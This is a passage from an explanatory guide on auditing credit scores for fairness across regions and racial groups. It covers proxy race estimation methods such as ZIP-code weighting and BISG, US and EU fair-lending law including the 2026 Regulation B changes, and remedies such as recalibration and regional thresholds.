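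The arithmetic of Lake and Ridge shows how the method dilutes a gap. Suppose there are two ZIP codes, 60% and 10% Black, each with the same number of people who score 650. In both, 61% of the Black residents with that score fall behind and 47% of the others do. The overall rates are 55.4% and 48.4%. Counting people in fractions gives a rate of 54.4% for "Black" borrowers and 50.6% for everyone else, so a 14-point gap becomes one of about four points. If each group's rate is the same everywhere, the general formula is

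measured gap = true gap × V / (s̄ × (1 − s̄))

where s̄ is the average share of Black residents across ZIP codes of equal size and V is the variance of that share. The multiplier here is 0.27. It would be 1 in a completely segregated country and 0 if every ZIP code had the same make-up.

Dilution alone should still leave a small gap, though, and a sample of a million people should be large enough to detect a four-point gap. Something else probably reduced it further, possibly that people in mostly Black ZIP codes fall behind on payments a little less often than people of the same race and score elsewhere. The test also needs the share of Black people at each score, rather than their share of all residents in the ZIP code. Black people have lower scores on average, so in a ZIP code that is 30% Black, they will usually make up more than 30% of the people who score 550 and less than 30% of those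 who score 800.

VantageScore's published figures may even contain traces of a gap. In the 2018 test, a band counted as biased only if its chi-squared statistic exceeded 8.844. That is the Bonferroni limit for 17 bands, instead of the usual 3.84, and it makes a clean result less convincing. Added up across all the bands, the statistics for African-Americans with credit cards come to 37. With a perfectly calibrated score, it would average 17 and exceed 27.6 only 5% of the time. The total for mortgages is 35. (For Hispanic people, the totals are 21 and 15, which could easily be chance.)

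This test is rough because counting people in fractions changes how much the statistics vary by chance. The statistics also don't show the direction of the differences. Still, totals of 37 and 35 are hard to reconcile with the claim that the tests were conclusive.

ZIP codes can work better for other questions. In ZIP codes where more than 60% of residents were Black, the median credit score was 602, almost the same as the true median of 604 for Black people nationally. Two errors may have cancelled out. These ZIP codes include some non-Black residents with higher scores, which raises the median, but leave out Black people who live in more mixed and often richer areas, which lowers it. A lender couldn't assume that these errors would also cancel out in its own data.

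### Estimating race from surnames and addresses

The usual alternative in US lending is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates the probability that someone belongs to each racial group from their surname and address. The CFPB used it in a series of car-lending cases that began with Ally Bank in 2013, and the platform that Coots and colleagues audited also relied on it. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula:

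P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) / total

where the total is the sum of the same product over all races. For example, suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are White. If 0.02% of all Black Americans live in the person's area and 0.005% of all White Americans do, the products are 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008 and 0.6 × 0.005 = 0.003. The probability that this person is Black is 0.008/0.011, or 73%.

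The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live. Xin and colleagues point out that this is often untrue, because relatives who share a surname may live near one another.

They tested a version that also uses first names on 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, where people state their race when they register. When they gave each voter the most likely label, it was correct for 81% of them. This is close to the accuracy in the low to mid 80s that *STRATA* (2025), a paper on a rival method, reports for BISG. But the errors were far from even. The method labelled 140,072 of the 433,825 Black voters as White, or 32%, while it got 91% of White voters right. (The 73.9% accuracy that Xin and colleagues report for Black voters is the share of people labelled Black who really were.)

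Xin and colleagues then gave each voter the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code. These premiums were $2.66 a month higher for voters who reported being Black than for those who reported being White. Wrong labels alone would have reduced this gap to $1.71, because many of the people labelled Black were White. But the gap between people labelled Black and people labelled White was $3.42, more than the true gap.

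The likely reason is that the method uses addresses. It is more likely to label someone Black if they live in a mostly Black area, and premiums tended to be higher in those areas. The people it labelled Black therefore included some White residents of ZIP codes with high premiums and left out many Black residents of ZIP codes with lower premiums. After controlling for age, sex and each ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was still larger with the labels ($2.27) than with stated race ($1.74).

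This dataset is an extreme case, because its premiums varied only by ZIP code, age and sex, so race could matter almost only through where people lived. A credit score uses individual records, so dilution might well be the larger effect there. *STRATA* cites research on small-business lending in which errors in estimated race biased the measured gap in approvals by up to 43%. According to Xin and colleagues, that research found the gap was understated. A lender therefore can't correct its figures by assuming that BISG always overstates or always understates gaps.

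*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) examines a common approach that assigns people to a group if their estimated probability of belonging to it passes a cut-off, such as 80%, and leaves out the rest. This tends to select people from areas where one group predominates, so any advantage or disadvantage of living in those areas counts as a difference between groups, which determines the direction of the error. The result can change a lot with the cut-off.

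The alternative is to weight each person by their probability of belonging to each group, as VantageScore did with ZIP codes. Chen and colleagues show that the error then depends only on whether group membership is related to the outcome among people with the same surname and address. If members are treated worse than non-members who share their surname and address, weighting understates the gap. In the first version of Lake and Ridge, where members did worse than their neighbours, weighting by regional shares gives a gap of 4 points instead of 15. In the version where everyone in a region had the same TPR, it gives the correct overall gap of 8 points. Weighting therefore captures a gap that comes from where people live but misses much of a gap between neighbours, and the lender can't tell from the results which situation it is in.

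More data does not solve the problem. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) notes that, under realistic conditions, neither weighting by probabilities nor using each person's most likely race converges on the true gap as the sample grows. A lender with a million loans could therefore get a very precise but wrong estimate. Comparing the two approaches is still worthwhile, and Coots and colleagues found that they gave similar results. But both start from the same estimated probabilities, so they can share the same errors.

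A newer method called BIRDiE is designed to correct the bias by comparing people with different surnames in the same place. Because surnames are linked with race, these comparisons can reveal the gap between racial groups. As Xin and colleagues explain, this requires that surname be unrelated to repayment or approval once race, location and the other recorded facts are known. This assumption is plausible for a score that never uses names, but it could fail if, for example, some surnames are more common among recent immigrants with short credit files.

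### Using two datasets to narrow the range

A lender that doesn't want to rely on such assumptions can report a range instead. In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) study what an auditor can learn by combining a lender's records, which contain outcomes but not race, with another dataset such as the census, which links race to surnames and places. They prove that many common measures of disparity still can't be determined exactly, but the auditor can calculate the full range of values consistent with both datasets.

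The range of possible TPRs for a group shrinks when the extra data separate the groups better. In the first version of Lake, members' TPR could be anywhere from 60% to 100%. Suppose surnames divide Lake's repayers into two halves, one with 95% members and a TPR of 70.75%, and the other with 25% members and a TPR of 81.25%.

| | Repayers | Members | Approved | Fewest members approved | Most members approved |
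|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surnames common among members | 500 | 475 | 353.75 | 328.75 | 353.75 |
| Other surnames | 500 | 125 | 406.25 | 31.25 | 125 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 | 760 | 360 | 478.75 |

The fractions are averages. The lender must have approved between 360 and 479 of the 600 members, so their TPR is between 60% and 80%. Using surnames halves the range but doesn't show which group has the higher TPR. If the TPR is 60% for members, it is 100% for others, but if it is 80% for members, it is 70% for others.

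Ranges are frustrating to use, but a lender that gets a single figure from BISG with the same data is relying on assumptions to remove the remaining uncertainty. The range is also correct only if the shares used to calculate it are correct, so if the lender has to estimate what share of people with each surname repay, the true range will be wider still.

### Asking people or matching records

Where the law allows it, a lender can ask a random sample of applicants which group they belong to. This avoids guessing, but people the lender refused may be less willing to reply. In the first version of Lake, the lender approved 420 of the 600 members and 340 of the 400 others. If half of the approved people and a fifth of the refused people reply, the lender will hear from 210 approved and 36 refused members, and from 170 approved and 12 refused others. The TPRs among people who replied would be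 85% for members and 93% for others, so the measured gap would be 8 points instead of 15.

The lender can correct this error because it knows whom it refused. It counts each reply from an approved person as two people and each reply from a refused person as five, which restores the original figures. It should also weight replies by region and score band where response rates differ. Weighting can't correct for differences the lender doesn't know about. For example, group members who distrust the lender may be less likely to reply and may also have thinner credit files.

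The lender might already know the race of its mortgage customers, since mortgage lenders have to record it, but it would be risky to treat those customers as typical of everyone else. *Credit Access in the United States* cites several studies of mortgage data that found credit score gaps of 10 to 60 points between racial groups, while the gap between Black and White people in the whole population was 98 points. People who apply for mortgages tend to have better credit than people who don't, so looking only at applicants can hide much of the gap.

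The most accurate option is for a trusted third party that already has data on people's race to match it to the lender's records. The lender sends the scores and outcomes, and the third party adds race and returns only totals for each group. *Credit Access in the United States* used a similar method, linking a credit bureau's records to census answers through scrambled identifiers. The Census Bureau checked the results before release to make sure they didn't expose anyone's personal information.

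Even these records have gaps. The Census Bureau can link someone only after matching their census answers to an identification key, which it did for 92% of White people, 88% of Black people and 80% of Hispanic people. About 5% of people in US households were also missing from the 2010 census. These losses are small compared with BISG mislabelling a third of Black voters. Access is a bigger problem, because such a project needs a government agency's agreement and can take years. It makes more sense for a credit bureau or a regulator to arrange one for a widely used score than for each lender to try.

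### What a regional check can still establish

None of this affects what a regional check shows about regions. If the lender turns away 30% of creditworthy applicants in Lake and 15% in Ridge, those in Lake are twice as likely to be wrongly refused, whatever the racial makeup of the two regions. The lender can check Lake for thin credit files, missing data or a badly fitting score without estimating anybody's race, and fixing the problem would help creditworthy applicants there of any race.

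A regional gap can also justify investigating a protected group further. The analyst can plot each region's TPR against the group's estimated share of the region's repayers. If the group has a lower TPR, the regional TPR tends to fall steadily as that share rises, as it does between Ridge and Lake. Unemployment, thin credit files or anything else that is worse where more members live can produce the same pattern, so the next step is to compare areas with similar economic conditions and credit files but different shares of the group. If the pattern remains, the lender has a stronger case for paying for a survey or a match.

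If there is no pattern, the lender has learned much less, because differences between groups can offset differences between places. The report should state that the lender found no regional sign of a group gap and say how large a gap could exist without appearing in the regional figures. If the lender has a budget for a small survey, mixed areas are the best place to start, because the regional figures put almost no limit on each group's possible rates where groups are evenly mixed. The figures already limit the possible rates for a group that makes up nearly all of an area's repayers.

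## Deciding what to do about a gap, and what the law allows

A regional gap alone does not show that a US lender has broken the law. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids discrimination by race, sex, age and several other characteristics, but not by where someone lives. A lender could refuse 41% of good borrowers in South and 15% in North without illegally discriminating against anyone. The gap becomes a legal problem if it mainly affects a protected group, or if the lender used region to treat such a group differently.

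### What a claimant has to prove

A disparate impact claim has three steps, and a regional check is more useful at the second and third than at the first.

The person suing must first show that a specific policy excludes a protected group more than others. The usual evidence is an approval ratio, the group's approval rate divided by a comparison group's. If a lender approves 45% of Black applicants and 60% of White applicants, the ratio is 0.75. US employment regulators have treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign since the 1970s. Many lenders use the same figure, although no federal credit law sets it as a limit.

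Approval ratios need only applications and decisions, and the lender has complete records of both. A TPR also depends on an estimate of how many refused applicants would have repaid, which the other side's expert can challenge. As Lake and Ridge showed, a regional gap can also appear even when the lender treats members of the group exactly like their neighbours. Regional error rates can therefore support a claim at this step but can't replace a comparison of groups.

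The lender must then show that the policy serves a legitimate business need. Good calibration in every region supports the lender's argument that the threshold reflects risk, but an AUC near 0.5 within a region undermines it.

Finally, the claimant can still win by showing that a less harmful policy would meet the lender's need equally well. The lender's own tests can be important evidence. If its files show that it found an equally profitable model with half the gap and rejected it without giving a reason, the claimant can present that model as the alternative.

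A disparate treatment claim, by contrast, requires intent. A regional gap could be circumstantial evidence of intent if, for example, loan officers overrode the score to refuse applicants mainly in Black neighbourhoods.

### Whether US credit law still allows disparate impact claims

For almost 50 years, Regulation B recognised disparate impact, which it called the "effects test". The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule in force since 21 July 2026, now states that ECOA does not provide for disparate-impact claims. The agency received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it unchanged.

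The CFPB's main argument is that ECOA has no wording about the effects of an action. The Supreme Court has usually relied on such wording when it has allowed disparate impact claims under other laws. The Fair Housing Act, for example, makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. ECOA forbids only discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics, a phrase the CFPB reads as limited to intentional discrimination.

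Opponents reply that in 2015 the Supreme Court also allowed these claims under section 805 of the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans and has no wording about effects either. This is the most awkward of their replies for the CFPB, which answers that section 805 contains an exemption for appraisers that would be pointless unless the section covered disparate impact, and that ECOA contains nothing comparable. Opponents also point out that ECOA requires courts setting punitive damages to consider how far a violation was intentional, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB responds that this could refer to degrees of intent.

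The legislative history favours the opponents. A Senate report on the 1976 version of ECOA said that courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices, and it cited as a guide the employment case that established disparate impact. The CFPB does not dispute this, but argues that a committee report can't add something missing from the law itself.

The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows disparate impact claims. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have accepted such claims with little analysis, and two others have assumed without deciding that the Act allows them. Since 2024, judges have had to interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, considers it unclear whether courts will agree with the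 CFPB.

Two lawsuits challenge the CFPB's changes to Regulation B. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed the first in Washington in May 2026. According to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), the plaintiffs argue that the rule contradicts ECOA, that the CFPB answered comments inadequately and that its acting director lacked the authority to issue the rule. They did not ask the court to suspend it while the case continues. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed the second suit on 29 October, according to NCLC's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). NCLC is an advocacy group and represents the plaintiffs in the second case, so its view that the rule is unlawful is one side's argument.

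The rule still forbids using a neutral criterion as a proxy "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals based on protected characteristics". Since this includes advantaging people, a lender trying to close a gap could break the rule if it favours certain postcodes because most of their residents belong to a particular racial group.

Some lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could still estimate applicants' race to check their own compliance. Others wanted it to say that statistical imbalances alone don't prove disparate treatment. The CFPB declined both requests. It said the first would require too much detail for a regulation and the second was for the courts to decide. Lenders therefore face no new ban on estimating race to check their compliance, but they have no official assurance that it is allowed.

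### Where disparate impact claims remain possible

The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate impact claims over mortgages, home equity loans and home improvement loans. The housing department, HUD, has regulations on how these claims work, including what counts as a sufficient justification and who has to prove it, but in January 2026 it proposed removing them. The National Apartment Association's *HUD Proposes Eliminating Disparate Impact Regulations* quotes HUD's argument that courts should decide these questions instead of a federal agency. Removing the regulations would make claims less predictable, but it would not overturn the Supreme Court's 2015 decision allowing them.

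State law matters more for credit cards, car loans and personal loans. Every state except Mississippi has a law against credit discrimination, according to NCLC, and some of these laws cover disparate impact. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders in writing that a credit decision with a disparate impact may be illegal there. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance saying they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending, which the NFHA (2026) welcomed. However, New Jersey's rule on disparate impact faces a legal challenge.

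A lender that stops checking for disparate impact is therefore taking a risk even if the CFPB's rule survives. People have five years to sue under ECOA. The Act protects a lender that follows an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down, but not against claims under the Fair Housing Act or state law. A national lender would find it simplest to run one check that meets the strictest state's standard.

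### European rules on scoring and place

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Providers will have to examine their data for bias and take account of the geographical setting in which a system will be used. Geography would be an issue, for example, for a score developed on borrowers in Paris and then used in rural Brittany. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

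The Act also allows developers to use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it afterwards. Sex, age and address do not count as sensitive data under this rule, so a lender can compare regions under the ordinary data protection rules.

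Some national laws protect place of residence more directly than US law does. France's Penal Code has listed place of residence as a ground of discrimination since 2014, and refusing someone a service on that ground can be a crime. In Germany, section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act forbids using a score calculated from address data alone, and a lender that uses address data among other inputs must tell the person beforehand. The EU's Court of Justice expressed doubt in 2023 that section 31 is compatible with EU data protection law, so a lender should check whether it still applies before relying on it.

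### Choosing a response

The options below start with the ones a lender should normally try first. The last column is a rough guide to US law, and a lender will need legal advice on its own case.

| Response | Effect on error-rate gap | Effect on calibration gap | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct data errors | Removes the part they caused | Removes the part they caused | Very low |
| Change or drop a variable | May shrink it, sometimes at a cost in accuracy | Could shrink or widen it | Low if the aim is accuracy |
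| Add better data | Usually shrinks it | Usually shrinks it | Low if the same rules apply to everyone |
| Recalibrate for everyone | Usually little | Leaves most regional differences | Low |
| Recalibrate by region | Could shrink or widen it | Closes it | High, because address changes the score |
| Replace the model | Varies | Varies | Low to moderate |
| Lower the threshold for everyone | Eventually shrinks it | None | Low |
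| Set regional thresholds | Can close the TPR gap but widen the FPR gap | None | High and unsettled |

#### Check the data first

In the invented region East, a faulty data feed cut the TPR from 85% to 55%. Fixing the feed would restore both the TPR and the calibration without changing the model or the threshold. The analyst should look for fields that are missing more often in one region, dates when a data supplier changed, and local lenders that stopped reporting to the credit bureau. The lender should then rescore the applicants it refused because of the error and invite those who now pass to apply again.

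#### Find the variables behind the gap

If the data are sound, the analyst can compare good borrowers in the two regions and calculate how much each variable contributes to the difference in their average scores. In a simple points-based score, these contributions add up to the whole difference. Good borrowers in one region might score 24 points lower, with 14 points due to shorter credit histories, 6 to higher card balances and 4 to everything else. For more complex models, Hurlin and colleagues set one variable to the same value for everyone and check whether the model then passes their fairness test.

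After finding the variable, the lender should see whether it can measure the same thing better before deciding whether to remove it. For example, it could give less weight to a short credit history when the person has years of rent payments on record. Credit history may predict repayment well in both regions, and if it does, dropping it would make the score less accurate for everyone.

#### Add better data

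Better data can improve both test results because they help the score separate good borrowers from bad ones. Suppose rent records let the lender divide the 300 people in South's 0.70 band into 200 with an 85% chance of repaying and 100 with a 40% chance. At a threshold of 0.85, the lender approves another 170 good borrowers and 30 bad ones. South's TPR rises from 59% to 81%, and the score stays perfectly calibrated.

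The same records would probably help in North too. If they divide the 0.70 band there in the same proportions, North's TPR rises from 85% to 95%. The regional gap then falls from 26 points to 13, and the lender approves more good borrowers in both regions. The gain would be smaller if fewer people in South had rent records, so the lender should compare coverage between regions before it pays for a new source.

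#### Recalibrate

Recalibration replaces a score's predictions with rates closer to those the lender has observed. In Valley, the lender could replace the predicted default rates of 2%, 5%, 10% and 25% with the actual rates of 3%, 7%, 14% and 18%.

This fixes the calibration but can open a gap in error rates. Suppose Coast has the same number of loans in each band as Valley, and the lender approves anyone with a predicted default rate below 20%. At first it refuses the highest band in both regions, and the TPR is 78% in Valley and 80% in Coast. After recalibration, Valley's highest band has a predicted rate of 18%, so the lender approves everyone in Valley. Valley's TPR rises to 100% while Coast's stays at 80%. An analyst who looked only at the TPRs would think the lender had made things worse, even though it had corrected a real error.

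A single recalibration for both regions avoids using location but does not fix the problem. The combined default rate in the highest band is 21%, which is too high for Valley and too low for Coast, and the lender would still refuse that band in both regions. Recalibrating by region would treat two people with identical files differently because of where they live, which carries much the same legal risk as regional thresholds. A safer option is to look in individual records for something that explains why Valley differs.

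*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to equalise one kind of error between groups while keeping scores calibrated. It replaces the scores of some randomly chosen people in the better-served group with that group's average. This lowers the average score of the group's good borrowers until it matches that of good borrowers in the other group.

Even this method would not work for North and South. If the lender gave everyone in North the regional average of 86%, North's good borrowers would still score higher than South's good borrowers, who average 79%. Where the method works, it equalises errors by making the score less accurate for one region, which a lender would find hard to justify to people in either region.

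#### Replace the model

Researchers disagree about how much a more advanced model helps borrowers whom existing scores serve poorly. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores: Performance and Equity*, compared a widely used US credit score with their own machine-learning model. Their model was more accurate for young, low-income and minority borrowers, largely because it handled poor-quality data better, and those groups rose in the rankings as a result. But Fuster and colleagues found that Black and Hispanic mortgage borrowers benefited less than others from more sophisticated models, and Blattner and Nelson found that a more complex model did little to solve the problem of thin files.

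Different comparisons may explain some of the disagreement. Albanesi and Vamossy compared their model with a commercial score, whereas Blattner and Nelson compared models built from the same records. A lender might gain a lot from replacing an old score but little from replacing a recent model. If several candidate models are about equally accurate, the lender can choose the one with the smallest regional gap with almost no loss of accuracy. It should choose the model using one set of borrowers and check the gap on another, because the chosen model's gap may be small partly by chance.

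#### Move the threshold for everyone

Lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.70 cuts the TPR gap between North and South from 26 points to 10. This doesn't change the scores or their calibration, and the same rule still applies to every applicant.

If a default costs four times as much as a repaid loan earns, closing the gap this way cuts the lender's total profit across the two regions from 675 units to 450. Lowering the threshold only in South would leave a profit of 525 and bring the TPRs to 85% in North and 87% in South, but it would raise South's FPR from 22% to 59%. The lender would approve 210 more good borrowers and 90 more defaulters. That is about 2.3 repaid loans for each default, and the lender needs four to break even.

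### The Philadelphia Fed's experiment with regional thresholds

Meursault and colleagues tested regional thresholds on the US credit records that had shown a six-point TPR gap between LMI areas and elsewhere. They left the threshold outside LMI areas unchanged and lowered the one inside until the TPR was about 91% in both.

This is a variation on a method from Hardt and colleagues, which finds the most profitable pair of thresholds that gives both groups the same TPR. Their method usually raises one threshold slightly and lowers the other. Meursault and colleagues lowered only one, so that nobody outside LMI areas would lose a loan.

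They tried three versions:

- The strong version lowered the LMI threshold until the TPR gap closed in the training data.
- The medium version moved it 66% of the way.
- The weak version moved it 33% of the way.

For example, if the single threshold were at the 40th percentile of scores and the strong version at the 30th, the medium version would be at about the 33rd and the weak version at about the 37th. A regulator or lender could choose any point between the single threshold and the strong version, depending on how much profit it would give up for a smaller gap.

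The researchers set these thresholds on training data and then applied them to later borrowers. They measured profit as TP − 4 × FP and scaled it so that the best result was 1,000:

| Model and thresholds | TPR gap | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, one threshold | 7 points | Just below 990 |
| XGBoost, one threshold | Not closed | 1,000 |
| XGBoost, strong version | About 0 | Just under 995 |

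For a lender already using XGBoost, closing the gap cost about 0.6% of profit. For a lender still using logistic regression, both switching to XGBoost and adopting the strong version closed the gap and raised profit by about half a percent. Treating good borrowers equally would use up roughly half the profit gained from the better model. But a lender that has already upgraded, or could upgrade anyway, still gives up the 0.6%.

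The effects on borrowers in LMI areas were larger than one would expect from the profit figures. The share of all LMI consumers who got a loan they could repay rose from 58.6% to 68.2%, and the share who got a loan and defaulted rose from 2.3% to 4.1%. The default rate among approved LMI borrowers would rise from 3.8% to 5.7%.

These figures don't fit well with the reported loss of profit. By the paper's measure, 9.6 more good borrowers and 1.8 more defaulters per 100 people would raise profit by 9.6 − 4 × 1.8 = 2.4 units. If it took six repaid loans to offset one default, as for a typical prime credit card, the same change would lower profit by 1.2 units. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so the 0.6% is best taken as a sign that the loss was small.

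The experiment also used a hypothetical lender. The researchers combined records from many lenders and ignored interest rates and loan sizes. They warn that an individual lender might see different results. A lender could repeat the experiment on its own past applicants before changing any threshold, as long as it accounts for the missing outcomes of applicants it refused.

### Could a US lender use regional thresholds?

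Meursault and colleagues did not settle whether their proposal was legal. They suggested that lenders might use a special purpose credit program, an exception in ECOA that allows lenders to offer credit to people who would otherwise struggle to get it. In 2022, regulators were encouraging such programs.

That route is now much narrower for companies that lend for profit. Under the CFPB's 2026 rule, their programs may not use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. The lender must also show that the people a program serves would not get credit under its normal standards. The old rule also covered people who would get credit on worse terms. The agency has also withdrawn a 2020 advisory on setting up these programs, according to Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*.

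The new rule does not specifically ban programs based on an area's income. A lender might be able to offer one to residents of LMI areas who score between the two thresholds, since its normal rule would refuse all of them. The lender would have a reasonable argument that race played no part if it chose LMI areas because its score was less accurate there, but it could face a disparate treatment claim if its records showed that it chose them to approve more people of a particular race. No court appears to have settled the question, so a lender should try the other responses first.

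Raising the threshold in one region is riskier still. A lender that finds its score understates risk in a region might require a higher score from everyone who lives there. Good borrowers in that region would then be refused loans because of their neighbours' defaults, and if most of them belonged to a minority group, the policy would closely resemble redlining.

### What to record, who acts and when to repeat the check

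The lender should keep enough information for someone else to repeat the check. That includes the plan, the version of the score, the regional boundaries, the raw counts, the assumptions about refused applicants and the results of every test, including those that found nothing. The lender should also record which responses it considered, what each would have cost, who made the decision and why.

Regulation B requires lenders to keep records of consumer applications for 25 months after telling applicants the decision. Seeing whether a borrower defaults takes two years, so a lender that deletes its records on schedule could lose its records of refused applicants just as borrowers' outcomes become known. The lender therefore needs to keep the data for the check longer, with names removed where possible.

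A lender should assume that a court could one day read these records. Regulation B protects the results of some self-tests from use in lawsuits, but only if the test creates new information that the lender could not get from its loan files. A survey of applicants' race might qualify, but an ordinary regional check would not. The risk of disclosure is a good reason to involve a lawyer from the start, but the lender should still keep written records, because without them it can't show why it chose its policy.

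The lender should assign responsibilities before the results arrive. Someone who did not build the score should run the check. A credit committee with the power to change the model or threshold should hear from the compliance team and decide by a fixed date what to do about any gap above the tolerance. A lender that buys its score from a vendor still has these responsibilities. The CFPB states that a lender must make sure its scoring system is validated on the lender's own data once they are available. If the problem is in the vendor's model, the lender can ask for a correction, change its own threshold or switch vendors.

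The CFPB asks lenders to revalidate a score often enough to keep the system statistically sound, but sets no fixed interval. A full regional check once a year is reasonable. The lender should also repeat the check after changing the model, the threshold or a data supplier, and after a major local shock such as a factory closure.

Between full checks, the lender can watch for changes in who applies. A common measure is the population stability index:

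PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose the shares of South's applicants in the four score bands, from highest to lowest, change from 20%, 30%, 30% and 20% to 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. The index is 0.04, and the usual rule of thumb treats anything below 0.1 as a minor change. But the share of applicants above the 0.85 threshold has fallen from 50% to 40%, so the lender should track regional approval rates as well.

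Checking whether a remedy worked takes longer. If a lender introduces a new model in January 2027, the borrowers it approves that December will not complete a two-year outcome window until December 2029. The lender can get earlier indications by rescoring past applicants with the new model before launch and by tracking defaults in the first twelve months. It should record at the start how far it expects the gap to fall, for example from six points to three, so that the committee can compare the result with that figure.
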